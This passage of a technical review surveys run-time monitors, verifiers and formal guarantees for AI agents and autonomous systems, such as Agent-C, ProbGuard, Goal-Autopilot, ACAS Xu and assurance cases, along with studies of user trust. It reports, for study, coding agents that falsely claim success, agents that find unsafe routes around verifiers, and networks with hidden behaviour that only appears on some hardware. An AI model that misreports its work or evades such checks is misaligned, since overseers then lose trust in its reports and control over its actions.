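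If the model's weights are public, Agent-C can intervene while the model is writing the call. It goes back to an earlier point and generates a different continuation, a technique called constrained generation. Companies such as OpenAI don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C rejects the whole call and prompts the model again. Both versions enforce the rules. With the small model Qwen3-8B, though, constrained generation used fewer tokens and completed 42.1% of a set of retail tasks, compared with 36.5% for re-prompting.

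The soundness theorem guarantees that if the record satisfies the rules and Agent-C returns a tool call, the record still satisfies them with that call added. For a rule about the future, such as "after opening a file, close it", satisfying the rule means only that the agent can still comply. The agent may end the session with the file open, and Agent-C then reports an error. The guarantee is therefore stronger for prohibitions than for actions the agent must eventually take.

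Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline, and added 34 tasks in which the customer tries to obtain something forbidden. With Agent-C, GPT-5's conformance to the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%. The 83.7% appears to include the added tasks. On the ordinary tasks, GPT-5 without Agent-C followed the rules in 91.9% of retail tasks and 71.3% of airline tasks.

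The theorem predicts the 100% result, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The added tasks are better evidence that the rules are adequate, because the researchers listed the harmful actions for each task separately. No agent with Agent-C completed a harmful action. By the calculation for trials without failure, 34 tasks without harm support a harm rate of at most about 8% for attacks of the same kind.

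### Warnings before a rule is broken

Sometimes it is better to intervene before the agent proposes a forbidden action. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If it goes to fetch a parcel, it breaks no rule at first, but the risk grows with every minute.

ProbGuard estimates this risk from recorded runs. It describes each moment as a state made up of a few facts, such as "stove on, robot outside", and counts how often one state follows another. In the stove example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, so the estimated probability of that change is about 17%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, like the delivery robot's. As the agent runs, a model checker calculates the chance of staying safe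 from the current state, and ProbGuard intervenes if that chance falls below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

In driving tests, ProbGuard's earliest warning came 15.8 seconds before a violation, without false alarms, and 38.7 seconds before at stricter thresholds. In household tasks, prompting the agent again after a warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.4% and kept task completion at 80.4% of its original level. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6%, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

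A 65% reduction leaves about a third of the unsafe behaviour, so the system gives useful warnings but does not guarantee that the rule holds. The estimates also describe the agent that produced the recorded runs, so the supplier would need new estimates after an update to the agent's language model.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) instead proposes learning the model while the agent runs. The software watches the agent's actions, continually updates a Markov decision process and checks it with Storm. For an agent that repairs programs, it could estimate the chance of a successful repair or the expected number of remaining steps, which might indicate a loop if very high. The paper presents a proof of concept without measured results. One weakness is that the calculated probability of success assumes the best possible choices, so a low value is a good reason to intervene, but a high one doesn't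 show that the agent will choose well.

### Blocked actions and finished tasks

A check that blocks nearly every unsafe action may still leave very few tasks properly completed. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the ordinary τ-bench tasks, with 2,970 conversations in total. Some agents had a verifier, which was the same language model with a different prompt. It examined each action before execution and could reject it with an explanation.

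With GPT-OSS-20B, the verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions in the retail tasks. But the agents found other unsafe routes, and the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings.

The 94% refers to proposed actions, not tasks. If an agent proposes ten unsafe actions and the verifier has an independent 94% chance of catching each one, there is still about a 46% chance that at least one gets through. The verifier also doubled or nearly tripled token use. But it didn't cause the low success rate, since without it the agents completed only 0% to 2.6% of tasks safely.

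Some blocked agents recovered. In one airline task, an agent tried to change a booking without checking the customer's identity. The verifier rejected the change, and the agent then asked for identification and completed the task safely. More often, agents got stuck. Allowing longer conversations hardly helped in retail, where success stopped improving after 30 turns.

Agent-C's results look quite different, although Kamath and colleagues measure almost the same thing. Their "utility" counts only tasks that the agent completes while following the rules. The table compares the two studies on retail tasks. It also includes Kamath and colleagues' comparison tests of AgentSpec and of DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether an agent follows a policy.

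| Model | Check | Safe success without it | Safe success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 25.5% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 25.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent-C | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prompted verifier | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Prompted verifier | 2.6% | 2.9% |

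Stronger models are only part of the explanation, because Qwen3-8B, the smallest model in the table, did much better with Agent-C than GPT-OSS-20B did with its verifier. The kind of check probably matters more. In the three Qwen3-32B rows, which have the same tasks and scoring, the solver doubled safe success while the language-model judge cut it by more than half. One likely reason is that the solver applies exact rules to the company's actual data, so it makes fewer wrong rejections and catches more real violations. On airline tasks, though, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C with Qwen3-32B, and DynaGuard improved the results of a medium-sized model.

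The studies also differ in ways that make the gap hard to interpret. Sah and colleagues simulated customers with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, while Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5. A weak simulated customer can make a task fail whatever the agent does. Agent-C's violation score depends on the rules it enforces, whereas the other study counted violations with a separate auditing program. Neither study tested the other's check. For GPT-5, the gain in retail is about three tasks in 115. A buyer with a strong model should therefore expect Agent-C to make the agent safer, but not much more or less useful.

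The wider evidence is also thin. Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a scale from medicine, to rate the certainty of nine main claims from their survey. Two claims received Moderate and seven received Very Low, the lowest rating, which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of these seven claims rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains. Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They also call for independent replication of the τ-bench finding, which comes from a single study.

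### A guarantee against false reports of success

A run-time check can also apply to what an agent reports. An unattended coding agent may report that it has fixed a bug when it hasn't run the tests. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a system that prevents this under certain assumptions. A language model divides the goal into stages, each with a gate, a command that must run and succeed before the agent can move on. The system reports "done" only after the last gate succeeds. If a gate keeps failing, the system reports that it has stalled.

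Deng proves that if the system reports "done", the agent has achieved the goal. The theorem has three assumptions. Gate soundness means that whenever a gate's command succeeds, the condition it tests is true. Floor enforcement means that the system can't report "done" until every gate's command has succeeded. Plan coverage means that the gates' conditions together imply that the goal has been achieved. So if the system reports "done", all the conditions are true, and the agent has therefore achieved the goal.

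According to Deng, gate soundness and floor enforcement can be audited in the code. This is convincing for floor enforcement, which concerns one fixed program. It is less convincing for gate soundness, because a language model writes new gate commands for every goal, and a badly written command can succeed when the condition it tests is false.

There is no general way to audit whether a plan's gates cover its goal, and gaps in coverage caused the false reports in early trials. One goal asked for a file called hello.py, but the gates tested hellopy.py. Another goal listed several kinds of dangerous file path that a program had to reject, but the plan reduced them to one gate that a one-line check could satisfy. Deng added an auditor that compares the wording of the goal with the gates. It catches missing file names but can miss differences in meaning.

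The main experiment covered 70 tasks with three models and five repetitions, or 1,050 runs per system. Goal-Autopilot falsely reported success in 0.95% of runs. StateFlow, a similar system without the compulsory gates, did so in 25.05%.

In 300 paired runs on the 20 trap tasks, small programming problems that invite plausible but wrong solutions, the rates were 1.67% for Goal-Autopilot and 3.33% for StateFlow. This difference could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 4.33 percentage points in Goal-Autopilot's favour to 1 point against it.

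The advantage therefore comes from the other 50 tasks, which are real problems in open-source software from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. On these, Goal-Autopilot falsely reported success in five of 750 runs (0.67%), compared with a baseline rate of 33.7%. But it stalled in the other 745 runs and solved none of the problems. Over both sets of tasks, the auditor rejected the plan in 866 of the 1,050 runs before the agent did any work. A program that always answered "stalled" would have made no false reports. For an overnight job, a reported stall is still much better than a wrong patch, but a buyer should also ask for the success rate.

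### What every run-time guarantee depends on

Like the proof about the refund program, a run-time check supports a guarantee only if every action with an outside effect passes through it. Exceptions in the check can also undermine the guarantee. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, after three rejections in a row, the system carried out the last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 conversations and barely affected the results, but a supplier who promises that the check blocks every violation can't allow such an exception.

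The check must also read the true state of the data at the moment the action takes effect. Agent-C's guarantee assumes that no other process changes the data. Suppose two copies of the refund agent handle the same order at the same time. Each finds no earlier refund on record and pays 150 dollars. Both payments pass the check, but they total 300 dollars, which is above the 200-dollar limit. The shop can prevent this by locking the order so that no other payment can happen between the check and the update of the total.

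Blocking an action whenever any data have changed would be too strict. If a customer updates a phone number during the conversation, the refund may still be valid. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) measures how often such checks block harmless actions. It also cites earlier work in which formal monitors caught most attacks but raised an alarm on 29.3% of benign runs.

Finally, there must be a safe fallback when the check blocks an action. A car can brake, but a drone needs somewhere to land. The refund agent can usually leave the request for an employee. Stopping is less safe partway through a task. Suppose an airline's agent cancels a customer's flight to book another, and the check then blocks the new booking. The customer has no flight, although the agent broke no rule. The last safe point to stop was before the cancellation, so the check should have confirmed then that the new booking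 was allowed and a seat was on hold.

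## Testing whether the guarantee applies to the system in use

A proof applies to a model, and a statistical bound applies to the version and conditions that someone tested. The customer, however, relies on a particular machine in a particular building next month. To show that the guarantee carries over, the supplier has to list the assumptions behind it, find evidence for each one, monitor those that can change and say in advance when the guarantee lapses. For the hospital delivery robot, the list might begin like this:

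| Assumption | Evidence before use | Check during use | The guarantee lapses when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot runs release 3.2 | Checksum of the installed software | Version check at every start | The version changes |
| The lifts work | Maintenance records | Fault signal from the lifts | A lift breaks down, until it works again |
| The floor markers are clean | Inspection of both buildings | Share of markers that the camera reads | The camera reads fewer than 95% in a day |
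| The brakes work as they did in the trials | Stopping test on delivery | The same test every month | The robot needs more distance to stop |
| Trips resemble the 400 in the test | Records of those trips | Monthly count by ward and hour | The hospital adds a ward |

Counting failed deliveries instead would be a slow way for the supplier to notice a change. Suppose the robot normally fails on 3% of trips and the rate doubles. An alarm set to go off at seven failures in a batch of 100 trips would miss the doubling in about 61% of batches, and it would give a false alarm in about 3% of batches when nothing had changed. A check on the floor markers could detect a problem the same day.

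The hardest assumptions to list are those that seem too obvious to write down, for example that a series of correct decisions leads to a good result, or that two computers get the same answer to the same sum.

### Correct advisories and near-collisions

Verification tools have proved many properties of the networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A typical property is that the system commands a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. But the system issues a new advisory every second, and each turn changes the inputs for the next advisory. To find out whether the aircraft avoids a collision, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which the networks and the aircraft affect each other over time.

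Every advisory can satisfy the property while the sequence of advisories still fails to prevent a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet of another aircraft at the same altitude. In an invented example, the system commands a weak left turn at 1.5 degrees per second for ten seconds, then a strong right turn at 3 degrees per second for five. Both advisories are turns, as the property requires, but the aircraft ends up back on its original heading. At 200 feet per second, it has moved only about 390 feet sideways, so an intruder on the original line would still come too close.

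Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop under assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. If the system fails under these conditions, better sensors won't fix it.

Their method works backwards from near-collisions. It finds the positions one second earlier that could have led there and checks whether the networks would have issued the necessary advisory. It repeats this until no earlier position is possible, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, it has found a complete path from an ordinary start to a near-collision. The method rounds positions, speeds and headings before they reach the networks to keep the number of cases finite.

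The search usually found an unsafe path in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed such paths on the original networks, without rounding, and found near-collisions there too. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's line when the system turned it back into the intruder's path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

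A check of 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes, proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covers only the rounded version of the networks, so an operator relying on it would have to build the rounding step into the aircraft. The original networks failed again at 964 feet per second.

Random simulation could easily have missed some of these failures. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, batches of 1.5 million random encounters contained an average of 0.07 near-collisions. If near-collisions occur independently, about 93% of batches would contain none. The encounters were sampled evenly across the whole operating range, so these figures don't describe real air traffic. The networks come from an early prototype, so the results don't show that later versions of ACAS Xu have the same faults.

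### The same network on another computer

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. In the 64-bit format, the answer is 1. Subtracting before adding gives 1 in both formats, so the order of operations also matters. In a neural network, the order of additions can depend on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs processed at once.

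Rounding can break a property that is true on paper. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use:

SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|)

In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

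Such tiny errors can invalidate a verifier's result. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) chose images that only just passed a verifier's check that the network's answer was stable, then looked for permitted changes that altered the answer. They tested 64 images with each of five ways of running the same kind of network and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast method for graphics processors accounted for 32 of the 82 successes. Because the images had only just passed, these figures overstate the risk for ordinary images.

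For ordinary images, the risk of a false certificate depends mostly on whether the network's maker can be trusted. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates in three normally trained networks and found none for image changes of the usual sizes. He then deliberately altered the weights to magnify rounding errors. The networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but between 0.25% and 7.9% of their certificates were demonstrably false. The certifier could not detect the difference because it assumed exact arithmetic.

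In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave normally on one computer set-up and wrongly on another. The same network could have an accuracy of 98.11% or 0.11%, depending on the set-up. Every verifier they tested missed some of this hidden behaviour. They therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns what the deployed computer outputs.

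Rounding is probably a small risk for a supplier that trained its own network. A buyer who gets a network from an untrusted source has more reason to be careful. An ordinary accuracy test on the deployed hardware, with the settings used in operation, is an easy first step. It would expose a network with 0.11% accuracy, but not the ones that Murray altered.

As a more thorough remedy, Jia and Rinard recommend that anyone who offers a sound verifier state which implementations its results cover. The supplier can then fix the processor, the library and the order of operations. Szász and colleagues expect verifiers that are sound in practice to need strong assumptions of this kind. Another option is to restrict the network's weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, so the computer can round away any difference between implementations, but researchers know less about how to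 train such networks well.

Murray's solution is to leave room for rounding errors. Let m be the winning answer's lead over another answer, ε the largest permitted change to the image, and L a limit on how fast the lead can change with the image. An ordinary certificate of this type requires m > Lε, while Murray's requires, in simplified form,

m > Lε + allowance for rounding

If m is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the image passes because Lε is 1.5, which is less than m. If ε is 0.6, Lε is 3 and the image fails. The extra requirement did little harm in all but one of the models tested, and each check takes milliseconds. A proof tool has checked the theory, but the certifier is a separate, unverified program.

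Verifying the network's program code, including its arithmetic, would be more direct, but current tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues tried eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%.

### From the simulator to the hardware

The engineers of the space-debris robot found that physical parts also differ from their models. The robot picks a gripping point on the nozzle of a spent rocket motor, grasps the nozzle there and pulls the motor closer. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (2022), Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues divided the robot's 20 requirements among several methods. They used Dafny to prove properties of the software that filters the camera's three-dimensional image and chooses the gripping point. Monitors checked recorded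 data against eight requirements, including one that the robot grasps the target only at the chosen point.

Three requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor. One was that the target must be motionless before contact. The researchers ensured this by not moving the target, but a robot in orbit would need a way to check whether the target is moving.

Two requirements held in simulation but failed on the physical testbed, where one robot arm grasped a target held by another. The robot had to pull the target between 0.3 and 0.5 metres, but a safety mode in the arm limited the distance. It also had to grip with a force of 180 newtons, the gripper's maximum, which it could not always reach. The researchers lowered the minimum distance to 0.2 metres and accepted any force from 100 to 180 newtons.

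Weakening a requirement in this way is legitimate if the new version is still strict enough for the task, but someone has to check that it is. Farrell and colleagues based the new range on experiments. When they deliberately cut the force to 40 newtons, the target slipped out of the gripper, which the monitors correctly reported. These results don't establish how much force a heavier or spinning piece of debris would need.

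The Dafny proofs also have a gap, because the robot's Python software uses library functions that Dafny lacks, and the researchers replaced them with simplified versions. One of these removes distant points from the image, but returns the original image if it would otherwise remove every point. This allowed the researchers to prove that the result is never empty. If the Python function returns an empty image in that situation, the proof doesn't apply to the robot. The researchers also monitored this requirement, but only by checking log files after each run, so the monitors could reveal a violation but not prevent it.

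### Cameras and the limits of an environment model

An engineer can describe the motion of an aircraft in a few equations. An environment model for a camera would have to describe every image the camera might produce, in any light and with any person in view. There are 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a number with more than 362,000 digits. One formula can cover a set that large, but nobody has a formula for the images a camera could produce in a hospital corridor.

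Engineers can instead split the guarantee in two. They prove that the rest of the system is safe if the detector works, and estimate from trials how often it doesn't. For example, a proof might show that the hospital robot never touches anyone whom its detector reports in time. If the detector misses nobody in 2,995 independent encounters, its miss rate is at most one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A robot that meets 200 people a day could still miss one person every five days on average. Most of these misses might be harmless. No proof about the control program can make them rarer, but a second sensor could if it doesn't fail in the same situations as the camera.

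An underwater vehicle that inspects pipes faces similar problems with sonar. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the vehicle's developers verified both the neural networks that label the sonar images and some aspects of the closed loop. They used simulation to validate their models, and they included uncertainty about the surroundings in calculations made while the vehicle runs. A reader needs to see how these different kinds of evidence fit together.

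### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is good enough for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each is supported by something a reader can inspect, such as a proof or a test report. It also records assumptions and open doubts. The developers of the underwater vehicle used Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that links claims to the arguments and evidence for them. They also drew bowtie diagrams, which show a dangerous event in the middle, its possible causes on one side and its consequences on the other.

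Part of an assurance case for the claim "the hospital robot does not injure people" might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops for anyone its detector reports | Proof about the control program | The proof assumes a dry floor |
| The detector reports people in time | 2,995 encounters without a miss | Few of the people used wheelchairs |
| The detector gives the same answers on the robot as in the laboratory | The same test images on both computers | Nobody has repeated the test since the last library update |
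| Staff can stop the robot by hand | Drill with 20 employees | No night staff took part |

The last column is often the most useful to a buyer. For example, a hospital with many wheelchair users would know from this table to ask for more tests. An assurance case can still be persuasive but wrong, because the people who write it usually want the system approved. An independent reviewer can help by looking for reasons why each claim might be false, especially where a regulator will rely on the document.

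### After an update

The assurance case also makes updates easier to handle, because it shows which claims depend on the part that changed. The effects differ widely between kinds of evidence. For the shop's refund agent, they are roughly as follows:

| Change | Proof about the surrounding program | Failure rate from trials | Bound on the model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New language model | Still valid | Measure again | Calculate again |
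| Changed prompt | Still valid | Measure again | Calculate again |
| New tool | Prove again | Measure again | Calculate again |
| Changed program code | Prove again | Measure again | Still valid if the model's input is the same |

The proof still holds when the model is replaced, because Moon and Varshney's approach allows for any output. The trial results no longer apply, but the shop can reuse its test cases, grading program and definition of a failure.

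Changing the prompt can change what the agent does even if the code stays the same, because the prompt is part of the model's input at every step. A new line such as "be generous to loyal customers" could affect every refund the agent proposes.

New tools need the most care. Suppose the shop lets the agent issue store credit. The old proof didn't cover this action, so the shop has to run the verifier again. The rules restrict only refunds, so the verifier may well succeed even though the agent could give 500 dollars of credit to someone whose identity nobody has checked. The shop therefore has to revise the rules before it repeats the proof.

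Sometimes a supplier can reuse part of an old failure rate. A trip can fail with a new release only if it would have failed with the old one or if the two releases behave differently on it. Therefore

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of trips on which the releases differ

Suppose the supplier of the hospital robot replays the sensor recordings from 1,000 randomly chosen trips, and release 3.3 makes a different decision from release 3.2 on four of them. At 97.5% confidence, the two releases differ on at most 1.0% of all trips. At the same confidence level, the old failure rate is at most 5.2%, based on 12 failures in 400 trips. Adding the two limits shows that the new release fails on at most 6.2% of trips, at 95% confidence. This result is useful and requires no new trips, but it no longer supports the promise of "fewer than 5%".

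The method works less well for language models, which may word their replies differently each time. The shop would have to compare actions instead of words, and even then the actions might differ in many conversations.

Some agents keep learning while in use, so their behaviour changes without any official update. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that such agents continually check their model of the world against their surroundings. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot trained mainly in the main corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, but the robot has rarely been there and doesn't know about the forklifts. A verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has enough data.

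Delgrange also discusses a method that accepts a change in behaviour only if it is an improvement under every world model consistent with the data. The rule is attractive, but existing versions need a lot of data and don't scale to general settings.

### Extending proofs to general-purpose AI

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI systems that can take on almost any task. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, and a safety specification defines what is acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with a proof or with a bound on a probability. Whether this can work for a general-purpose system depends on all three.

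Writing the specification is already difficult. A payment limit is enough for one of the refund agent's rules, but "cause no serious harm" would have to cover medical advice, computer code and attempts at persuasion. Developers can more easily prove that a system follows a narrower rule, such as "run no code outside the sandbox", but the system could still do harm through what it tells people.

The world model is even harder, because it should cover all future effects that matter to the specification. The debris robot's engineers had trouble predicting even the force of its gripper. A proof that an AI-designed drug is safe would need a model of the human body and of differences between patients that nobody can measure completely.

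*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers part of this objection by arguing that a world model doesn't have to be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people use the system. Where possible, the model should also overestimate the range of effects. But this caution makes a system less useful. A car that assumed ice everywhere would drive too slowly on dry roads, and an assistant that had to rule out every harmful use of its answers could answer very few questions.

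The framework also allows several world models instead of one, but this helps only if one of them is accurate enough. Suppose a verifier shows that the risk of disaster is at most one in a million under every model on the list, and there is a 1% chance that all of them are wrong in some important way. The best overall bound is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. Better proofs can't lower this figure much. Only better evidence about the world can.

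Progress seems most likely on the verifier. Miyazono (2025) argues in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* that automation and AI could soon make up for the shortage of verification specialists. This is plausible, given how well language models already write Dafny proofs. But automating proofs makes them easier to produce without making the world model more accurate.

In 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concluded that these techniques could not yet provide strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave. It also named more limited targets: code written by AI, the software around a model and the measures that contain it. These are more promising because the world model mainly has to describe a computer, as in the proof about the refund program, and engineers understand computers far better than the human body.

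## How users understand and act on a stated guarantee

A guarantee helps users only if it leads them to make better decisions about when to use the agent. Reliance is warranted when someone uses the agent for tasks it will do well and another method for tasks it will fail at. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes reliance, a choice, from trust, an attitude. Trust is easy to measure with questionnaires, but a person may trust an agent more without making better choices about when to use it.

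Suppose the hospital robot delivers 98% of parcels on time during the day but only 70% during evening visiting hours, when the corridors are full. A porter delivers 90% on time at any hour. Out of 100 day trips and 100 evening trips, nurses who always send the robot get 168 parcels delivered on time, those who always send the porter get 180, and those who send the robot by day and the porter in the evening get 188. If a certificate persuaded this last group to use the robot at all hours, they would trust it more, but 20 fewer of their parcels would arrive on time.

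### A display with three regions

Lyons, Arkin and their group designed a display for an operator who has to decide whether to send in robots. It plots the predicted chance of success against the mission's requirement, such as how close the robots must get to their goals. Lyons and colleagues then divide the graph into three regions:

| Region | Predicted chance of success | Advice to the operator |
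|---|---|---|
| High Confidence (Unsuccessful) | 0 | Abort the mission or change it, for example by using different robots |
| Uncertain | Between 0 and 1 | Avoid this region by changing the speed limits, robots or sensors |
| High Confidence (Successful) | 1 | Expect the robots to succeed the first time |

Users get the same advice in the middle region whether the chance of success is 2% or 98%. This is safer until the tool's predictions improve, though it seems wasteful. With a reliable probability, users could weigh the outcomes themselves. If a success gains 10 units and a failure loses 5, for example, sending the robots is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of success is above one third. But the group's tool was least accurate in the middle region, where it once predicted an 18% chance for a mission that succeeded 76% of the time. "Uncertain" therefore means both that the robots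 may fail and that the tool may be wrong about how often.

An operator who is told that a mission fails to meet its requirements also needs to know what to change. Arkin and colleagues planned a report that would list the unmet requirements and rank the program's actions by their effect on performance.

The successful region is harder to defend, because its label doesn't show that the prediction covers only the robots' program. In the earlier example, even with a perfect program, faults elsewhere, including the operator's mistakes, limited the mission's chance of success to 89%. Arkin and colleagues note that an operator's reliability depends on factors such as training, experience and stress, so it may be lowest in the most important missions. A caption could give the 89% next to the label. Lyons and colleagues call the display preliminary, and their physical trials tested the predictions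 but not whether the display helps operators make better decisions.

### Stated and observed accuracy

Experiments with simpler systems show that people respond to a stated figure. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked people online to predict whether speed-dating participants would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, people made a prediction, saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could then change their own. Some of the 1,994 subjects in the first experiment read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in an earlier test. Everyone saw the same model predictions.

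Subjects who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the others. After 20 dates, they all learned their own score and the model's, which was 80%. The stated accuracy then mattered much less, explaining 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from about 6% before this feedback. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

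The stated figures were all true. Yin and colleagues had built four models whose accuracies on 500 other speed daters matched these figures, but all four made identical predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment. The "95%" model therefore gave no better advice than the others, although people relied on it more. A correct guarantee can mislead a user in the same way if the user's cases differ from the tested ones.

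In a second experiment, with 757 subjects, the model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. The stated figure no longer had a detectable effect on people's reliance on the model if they saw it get 55% right in the first half, but it still had an effect if they saw it get everything right. In a third experiment, with 1,042 subjects, the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%, and this larger gap affected reliance even after people had seen the model get only 55% right. The accuracy people observed also affected their reliance, whatever figure they had read.

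A careful person would behave in roughly this way. A model that is right 90% of the time gets 16 or fewer out of 20 cases right in about 13% of samples, so a score of 80% gives little reason to reject the claim of 90% accuracy. The same model gets 11 or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 samples. A supplier who wants users' reliance to be warranted should therefore show them how the agent has done on their own cases.

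Low figures can also raise trust. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that people who judged whether a text was deceptive trusted a machine's predictions more when they read any accuracy figure, even 50%. Explaining the figure as a frequency removed nearly all of this increase.

### Labels, warnings and confidence figures

Telling people about a proof may have little effect on them, even though a proof can be stronger evidence than an accuracy figure. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited money and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group's adviser was a program with no quality label. A second group read that a reliable agency had certified the program as unbiased, and a third read that formal verification had proved that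 the program considered their investment preferences. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

The labels had almost no effect on trust. Participants reacted much more strongly when they read afterwards that the investment had succeeded or failed. The abstract also gives a median investment of 65,000 euros with the verified program, compared with 50,000, but these sums are hard to interpret because elsewhere it gives the amount participants had to invest as 10,000 euros. Tausch and colleagues also review earlier studies, which had mixed results. Seals on shopping websites raised trust in one study, while certification labels for AI had no effect in another.

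Confidence figures seem to change behaviour more, though not necessarily for the better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions and a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word.

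Marking uncertain words made people agree with the model more often, and showing uncertainty for each step made them check fewer outside sources. Neither reliably improved their accuracy. Agreeing more often was not in itself an improvement, because a person who accepted every answer would get four out of eight right. The uncertainty estimates may have been inaccurate, because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the overconfidence typical of current methods.

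Other displays lowered trust without clearly changing what people did. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. The two stronger warnings lowered trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and had little effect on the chatbot's influence. *PaperTrail* (2026) presents an interface that shows the evidence behind each claim in a model's answer. The interface also lowered trust and did not significantly change reliance, but the study was small enough to have missed a moderate change.

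Some results are more encouraging. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model when it was wrong. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, access to sources may help people spot incorrect answers, although citations can also increase trust when they support the answer poorly. The literature review in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) suggests more generally that accuracy figures and explanations can raise reliance, while stated uncertainty can lower it. Whether either change is good depends on how often the system is right.

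There is little evidence about agents, because nearly all of these experiments concern advice that a person can still reject. A shop whose agent pays refunds overnight has to decide in advance which requests to hand over to it. Only the participants in the study by Tausch and colleagues made this kind of decision, and they did so with imaginary money.

### Letting users check the rules

A verification tool may help more if people can see and correct what it verifies. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning assistant in which GPT-4 writes a plan and translates the user's requirements into temporal logic. The user confirms each rule in plain English and sets its strictness with a slider. A model checker then tests the plan, and GPT-4 gets up to three attempts to pass.

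Twelve people tried the full system, two reduced versions and the language model alone on tasks that included cooking a dinner and escorting quarrelling relatives to a hospital counselling room. They rated the full system higher than the language model alone for output quality, usefulness and their own satisfaction, but not significantly higher for ease of use. These ratings reflect participants' impressions and don't establish whether the plans were actually better. No version had the model checker without other features, so its separate contribution is unknown.

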